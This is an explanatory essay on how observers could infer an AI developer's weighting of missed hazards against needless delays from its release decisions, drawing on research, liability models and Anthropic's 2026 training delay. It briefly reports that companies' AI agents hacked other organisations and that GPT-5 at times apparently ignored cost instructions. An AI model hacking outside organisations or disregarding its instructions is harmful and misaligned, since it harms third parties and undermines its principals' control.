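The last column of the table points to a more serious problem. Including a probability in the prompt made the models more decisive, which raised the inferred cost of deferral. The threshold method assumes that correcting a belief leaves the costs unchanged. Yamin and colleagues tested this by giving the models accurate probabilities and predicting how much the models' decisions would improve if only their beliefs changed. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, which rose to 0.75 when the researchers let the inferred costs change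 as well. By analogy, an embedded evaluator who made executives write down a probability before a launch meeting might change how cautious the executives were.

Random errors in the stated probabilities mattered much less. Shifting the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the main cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. But the shifts went in both directions and largely cancelled out, unlike the errors of an observer who always overestimates the odds of hazard.

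### Telling the models what errors cost

Researchers can also tell an AI model how many times worse one type of error is than the other, then check whether they can infer the same ratio from its decisions. Yamin and colleagues found that the inferred ratios usually moved towards the ones they had specified. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning. The model may have ignored its instructions, or the method may have inferred the wrong ratio from its choices.

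A second study, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), tested whether six small models apply the weights they are given for two kinds of error. The cases came from 20 datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and education. The weight on failing to act when necessary ranged from a tenth of the weight on acting needlessly to ten times that weight. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated.

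Mentioning the costs also changed the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence was the same. A shift of that size could badly distort an estimate of k. Suppose an executive puts the probability of hazard at 5% in a questionnaire, then thinks about the consequences and acts on a probability of 25%. If the company holds the model back, an observer relying on the questionnaire would conclude that k is above 19, when the decision implies only that k is above 3. Observers should therefore ask for the probability both beforehand and when the decision is made.

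Training helped with both problems. The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples that kept the original probability and chose the action with the lower expected cost. After being trained to write out the calculation, three of the models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the problem had a familiar form. They did less well when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy, and some did worse than untrained models that reasoned step by step.

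Models like these would be a good test of the threshold method because the penalties for their errors are known and their decisions nearly always follow from their stated beliefs. An estimator that couldn't recover a penalty ratio of 10 from their choices would be unlikely to work on a company's decisions.

The study also removed one or both costs from some prompts. Without training, models identified what was missing in only 11 to 43% of cases when they answered directly. After training, they did so in at least 85% of cases, still answering directly. An AI adviser that recommends releasing or withholding a product without knowing what each error costs is supplying its own value of k.

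### Training a classifier on unequal costs

A developer could try to build its cost ratio into an AI evaluator by penalising missed hazards more heavily during training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can produce a worse evaluator even by the developer's own standard. The study compared two methods using image classifiers. The first gave one class, such as pneumonia in chest X-rays, 99 times the weight of any other during training. The second trained with equal weights and then applied the 99-to-1 ratio to the classifier's probabilities.

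Adjusting afterwards worked better on average in every task when the researchers measured performance by the 99-to-1 loss. The loss was 7% lower for pneumonia, 15% for pictures of maple trees and 27% for pictures of cats. The final classifications improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two other chest conditions.

The reason is that weighted training rewards a classifier for stating odds 99 times as high as the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a 10% probability of pneumonia, the best answer is 92%, and if it supports 50%, the best answer is 99%. Telling those two patients apart hardly changes the answer, so training does little to develop that skill. Autor and colleagues note that weighted training might still work well where the early stages of learning are very easy.

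The inflated probabilities would also mislead anyone trying to infer k. If the weighted classifier flags every X-ray to which it gives a probability above 50%, an observer who took 50% as the threshold would conclude that k was 1. But the classifier gives 50% when the evidence supports only 1%, so k is 99. If the classifier were trained with equal weights and a 1% threshold were applied afterwards, the observer could infer k correctly. A company could likewise make its decisions easier to interpret by having its safety team report unadjusted probabilities and leaving the weighting of errors to whoever decides on the launch.

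## Competition, liability and error as rival explanations

Suppose an observer had a complete list of a developer's decisions and the probabilities behind them, and estimated that the developer's k had fallen from 49 to 5 within a year. The company's leaders might have come to care less about harm. But k would also fall if a rival caught up, a new law capped the company's liability or a cautious executive left. The estimate could also fall while k stayed the same, if the company had started to misjudge its models.

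### Private and social costs

A developer's k reflects its own costs, such as lost revenue, lawsuits and fines, rather than the full harm to the public. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model how far decisions based on these private costs depart from what would be best for society.

In their model, a developer decides how many people may use a new algorithm. Each user pays a price v, and each additional user does expected harm h to every member of the population, for example by making fraud easier. The developer bears χ times the harm that one member suffers, so it releases the algorithm to everyone if

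v ≥ χh

A planner acting for all N members of the population, and for the developer too, would release it only if

v ≥ (N + χ)h

With χ = 1 and a population of a million, the developer accepts about a million times as much expected harm as the planner would. Real developers probably bear much more than one person's share, because victims can sue them and governments can fine them, but they would accept as little harm as the planner only if they bore all of it.

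Developers in the model are also more optimistic than society, so they use a lower h. A full release shows only that χh was no greater than v. Doubling χ and halving h leaves the decision unchanged, so an observer can't distinguish a developer that ignores most of the harm it expects from one that expects little harm.

A change in liability could separate these two explanations. If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, its decisions would match the planner's, provided the two agreed about the risk. A developer that underestimated the risk would still release too much, because it wouldn't expect to pay. The invented company loses $50 million by holding back and bears a tenth of a $10 billion disaster, so full liability would lower its threshold from 5% to 0.5%. A developer that puts the probability of hazard at 3% would then stop releasing such models, while one that puts it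 at 0.1% would keep releasing them.

The best policy also depends on which explanation is right. An earlier version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes that everyone agrees about the risks and recommends mandatory testing combined with liability. The 2026 version adds disagreement and recommends mandatory testing followed by a regulator's approval.

Liability usually has a limit, since a company can't pay more than it has. If the invented company could lose at most $2 billion, its threshold would be 2.5% and its k would be 39, whether the disaster did $10 billion of damage or $100 billion. Using the same threshold for both hazards would be evidence of a cap on liability, because leaders who cared about the harm itself would be stricter about the larger disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate liability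 policies. A developer that lost its cover would have more to lose from a missed hazard, so its k would rise even if its leaders' values hadn't changed. A rise in k soon after the loss of cover would point to this explanation, especially if developers that kept their cover didn't become more cautious.

Some harms may have almost no effect on k. If an algorithm harms users in a way they don't notice, perhaps by weakening their memory, they will pay as much for it as if it were harmless. In the model, the developer then has no reason to hold it back because of that harm.

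### What a restricted release shows

Developers in the model can also release an algorithm to a limited number of people to see what happens, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. A developer does this when χh is greater than v, because an immediate full release would then cost it more than it earned. It always tests on somebody instead of abandoning the algorithm, because the first few users provide the most information for the least harm. This result assumes that setting up a test costs nothing.

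The number of people in a test depends on the ratio of the value of what the developer expects to learn to the net cost of serving one more user in the meantime. For one plausible shape of the learning curve, the number grows with the square of this ratio. The ratio is lower for the planner, who counts harm to everyone. If it were half as large, the planner would test on a quarter as many people. A restricted release therefore suggests some caution, but may still be looser than society would want.

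Guerreiro and colleagues write that when they first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as exactly this kind of test. The restriction also gave Anthropic's partners time to fix their software, a benefit that the paper's model leaves out. The reason a restriction ends could show which purpose mattered more. A company that wants to learn should decide on wider release when the results are in, and sometimes decide against it, while one that wants to give defenders a head start should wait until they have patched their systems, even if it learns nothing new about its AI model.

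### Anthropic's share price

A delay is evidence of concern about harm only if the company loses something by it. In the fictional *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, analysts predict that a pause would cut Anthropic's value by 50 to 70%. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a real delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model, and the shares rose. Nolan reported a gain of roughly 7% when the market opened, and AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported that they closed 15.9% higher.

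If the delay itself made Anthropic more valuable, a company with no concern for safety would have delayed too, and the decision reveals nothing about k. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, mentions the view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. But there were several other reasons for the shares to rise:

- They had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters.
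- Other AI stocks were recovering as well. Alphabet gained 7.4% that day.
- Investors had heard rumours of strong November revenue. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), published 17 minutes after the market opened, linked the rise to these rumours and didn't mention the delay.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8 to 12%.

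The recovery had also begun before the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) links to a report of a 10.98% gain on the previous trading day.

Economists usually estimate an announcement's effect on a share price by subtracting the gain expected from the market's movement that day. If Anthropic's shares typically moved twice as much as the Nasdaq index, which rose 1.4%, the market would account for about three of the 16 percentage points. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short to know how they typically move, and the calculation can't separate the effect of the delay from that of other news about Anthropic.

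The cost of a six-week delay could also be too small to notice in a stock that could gain 11% in a day. If the next model would add $20 billion to Anthropic's annual revenue, postponing that revenue by six weeks would cost about $2.3 billion, or 0.2% of the company's value before the announcement.

The value of k depends on the cost of delay that Anthropic's leaders expected when they made the decision, and Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" amount of time. Investors' reaction to any extension in January would be better evidence, particularly if it were announced on a day with little other news. A fall in the share price would suggest that investors consider delay costly.

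### Rivals who catch up

Competition can change a company's release decisions without changing how much it cares about harm. In an invented example, a company always values the harm from a hazardous model at $5 billion. Holding the model back costs $100 million when its rivals are six months behind, but $400 million when they have caught up, because customers switch to them. If the rivals are also about to release a similar model, half the harm will happen anyway, so holding back avoids only $2.5 billion.

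| Rivals' position | Cost of holding back | Harm avoided if the model is hazardous | Threshold | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% | 49 |
| Level, with no similar release planned | $400 million | $5 billion | 8% | 11.5 |
| Level, about to release a similar model | $400 million | $2.5 billion | 16% | 5.25 |

If the model has a 4% chance of being hazardous, the company holds it back when its rivals are behind and releases it when they are level. An observer who treated k as a measure of concern would think the company's concern about harm had fallen to about a ninth of its earlier level, although the $5 billion had not changed.

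Agreements between companies have the opposite effect, because a delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors slow down too. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a public letter within hours of its publication, and some people in the industry saw the two companies' later training pauses as a direct result. The pauses also followed incidents in which the companies' agents hacked other organisations, so the letter may not have been the cause. Anthropic has argued that a pause would hold only if the other leading laboratories joined and could show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

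An observer could distinguish the effect of competition from a change in concern by looking for setbacks unrelated to safety, such as a competitor's shortage of chips. If a company becomes more willing to hold back similar models after such a setback, competition is the likelier explanation. A company that becomes more willing to do so when competitive pressure hasn't changed has probably come to care more about the harm.

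### Decisions made by several people

A company's k may depend on how it makes decisions as well as on how its executives weigh the two errors. Suppose three executives agree on a model's probability of hazard but have different thresholds for holding it back: 2% for the head of safety, 10% for the chief executive and 30% for the head of product. If they decide by majority vote, the company's threshold is 10% and its k is 9. If any of them can veto a release, the threshold is 2% and k is 49. Changing the voting rule would therefore change k more than fivefold even if each executive's threshold stayed the same.

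If the executives disagree about the probability, their decisions may not fit any single k, even when all three have the same k. Suppose each has a threshold of 10% and they vote on two models.

| | Executive 1 | Executive 2 | Executive 3 | Average | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 12% | 0% | 8% | Hold back |
| Model B | 8% | 8% | 35% | 17% | Release |

An observer who knew only the averages would conclude from Model A that k was above 11.5 and from Model B that k was below 4.9. Both conclusions are wrong, because every executive has a k of 9.

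Minutes recording each person's probability estimate and vote would show whether the individuals had changed their views or only the company had changed how it combined them. Without minutes, an observer could check whether a shift in k coincided with a departure or a new veto right. That would be weaker evidence, because a company that starts to care more about safety may hire or promote people who agree.

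### Delays meant to influence others

A company might announce a delay partly to persuade rivals to slow down or lawmakers to act. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also called for new laws. These laws, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors, would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match.

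The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's earlier call for a way to slow AI development was genuine. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's safety stance as part of a narrative that strengthens its market position. OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A company with that view might care a great deal about the harm a risky model could do and still release it, because it thinks restraint by one company achieves little.

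Ignoring influence can greatly inflate an estimate of k. For the company whose rivals are level and about to release a similar model, holding back at a 4% probability of hazard avoids expected harm of $100 million but costs $400 million, so the company would normally release. If it expects an announced delay to bring influence worth $350 million, the net cost falls to $50 million and it delays instead. An observer who left out the influence would infer that the company values the avoidable harm at more than $10 billion, when the true figure is $2.5 billion.

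Wanting influence isn't necessarily cynical. If one company's delay persuades four others to take more care, most of the harm it prevents may be harm that would have come from their models. But a delay that outsiders don't know about can't influence them, so private delays are better evidence of how a company weighs the risks of its own model. If a company ends its delay as soon as a bill passes or fails, with its safety work unfinished, influence was probably the main purpose.

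### Technical delays described as safety

A company whose model isn't ready has a reason to say it is delaying release for safety. Such a delay implies nothing about k, and neither does Meta's delay of Behemoth. A company could disguise a shortage of computing power in the same way.

How the company uses its staff and chips may show whether it delayed for safety or for another reason. Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from model-building teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, as Nolan reported. This suggests that it gave up something for safety, though some of those people may have had less to do while pretraining was on hold. Records showing that the chips for the next training run were ready in November would be stronger evidence, because they would rule out a hardware delay. For a finished model, an observer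 could compare tests from before and after the delay. If the model became much more capable but no safer, the company probably used the time to finish the product.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Companies also make mistakes, and an observer who wants to infer k must assume something about the kinds of mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data can replace that assumption.

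Armstrong and Mindermann describe a decision-maker as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and may be flawed. Only the actions are visible to an observer. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the decision-maker wants.

Suppose a developer held back a model with a 5% probability of hazard and released one at 2%. All of these descriptions fit:

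- The company has a k between 19 and 49 and makes no mistakes.
- It has a k of 1, but acts as if the odds of hazard were 30 times higher than they are.
- It has no preferences and follows a fixed rule.
- It wants to make both kinds of error, but always picks the action it likes least.

Observing more decisions wouldn't help, because each description can be extended to fit them.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest description doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description. Reversing both what the company wants and how it chooses adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse company in the list is about as simple as the sensible one. A company with no preferences needs only a program for the behaviour itself. A realistic account of human bias is probably longer, since it has to include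 details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language.

In practice, nobody believes that a company is trying to make errors and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree. They attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" that people haven't learned from observing behaviour, and they hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for data to determine the rest. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes up this problem by working out, for each of the models of behaviour that researchers use most, which reward functions remain possible and how far real behaviour can depart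 from the model before the inference goes wrong.

Restricted models can work well when there is enough data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and used them to improve route recommendations by 16 to 24%. Unlike drivers, who choose routes every day and soon learn which ones are slow, an AI company makes a few major launches a year and may never learn which of its models were hazardous.

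It would help to assume that a developer always misjudges the odds of hazard by the same factor, b. The two decisions above then imply that k multiplied by b is between 19 and 49. An observer could estimate b from the developer's forecasts of more ordinary events. If its stated odds of security incidents were typically five times too high, b would be 5 and k would be between 3.8 and 9.8. This estimate assumes that the developer misjudges rare disasters to the same degree as common incidents.

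It also assumes that the company overstated the odds by mistake. A safety team that fears missed hazards might overstate them deliberately, in which case the factor of five reflects its preferences and k goes back to between 19 and 49. Showing the team its past forecasts and the outcomes could help to distinguish the two explanations, because a mistaken team should lower its estimates and a deliberately cautious one has no reason to. This test also relies on a normative assumption, that people correct their mistakes when they see them.

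An observer can also mistake hidden information for error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often account for apparently random choices by assuming that the decision-maker saw something the researcher didn't. A company might release several models that an observer considers too risky, only for them to do much less harm than the observer's probabilities implied. A low k would explain the releases but not why the models did so little harm, so the company may have had better evidence than the observer.

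### How developers might respond to being judged

If regulators or customers judged developers by their estimated k, developers would have a reason to change the numbers used to estimate it. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse a similar problem with a tax that is lower for developers who expect more harm. If the tax depended on what developers said they believed, they would claim to expect more harm than they really did.

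A company that wanted a high estimate of k would understate the probability of harm. When that stated probability is low, holding a model back looks very cautious and releasing it looks harmless. A developer with a k between 19 and 49 could raise the estimate to between 190 and 490 by dividing all its stated odds of harm by ten. Its safety documents would then understate every risk, which could do more damage than having no estimate of k at all. If stated probabilities fell soon after the estimates began to matter, while test results stayed the same, an observer should suspect manipulation. The observer could also compare these probabilities with ones the company used where understating the risk would hurt it, such as in deciding how many people to assign to incident response.

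Guerreiro and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the regulator decide using its own beliefs and the results of a limited release, so developers gain nothing by misreporting their beliefs. This solution doesn't work for estimating k, which requires the developer's beliefs.

Companies could also manipulate the decisions themselves. Cancelling a model with a 0.1% probability of hazard would suggest a k above 999, but would cost the company very little if hardly anyone wanted the model. To guard against this, observers would need to estimate the revenue each decision put at risk and check whether the company was still cautious about its most valuable models.
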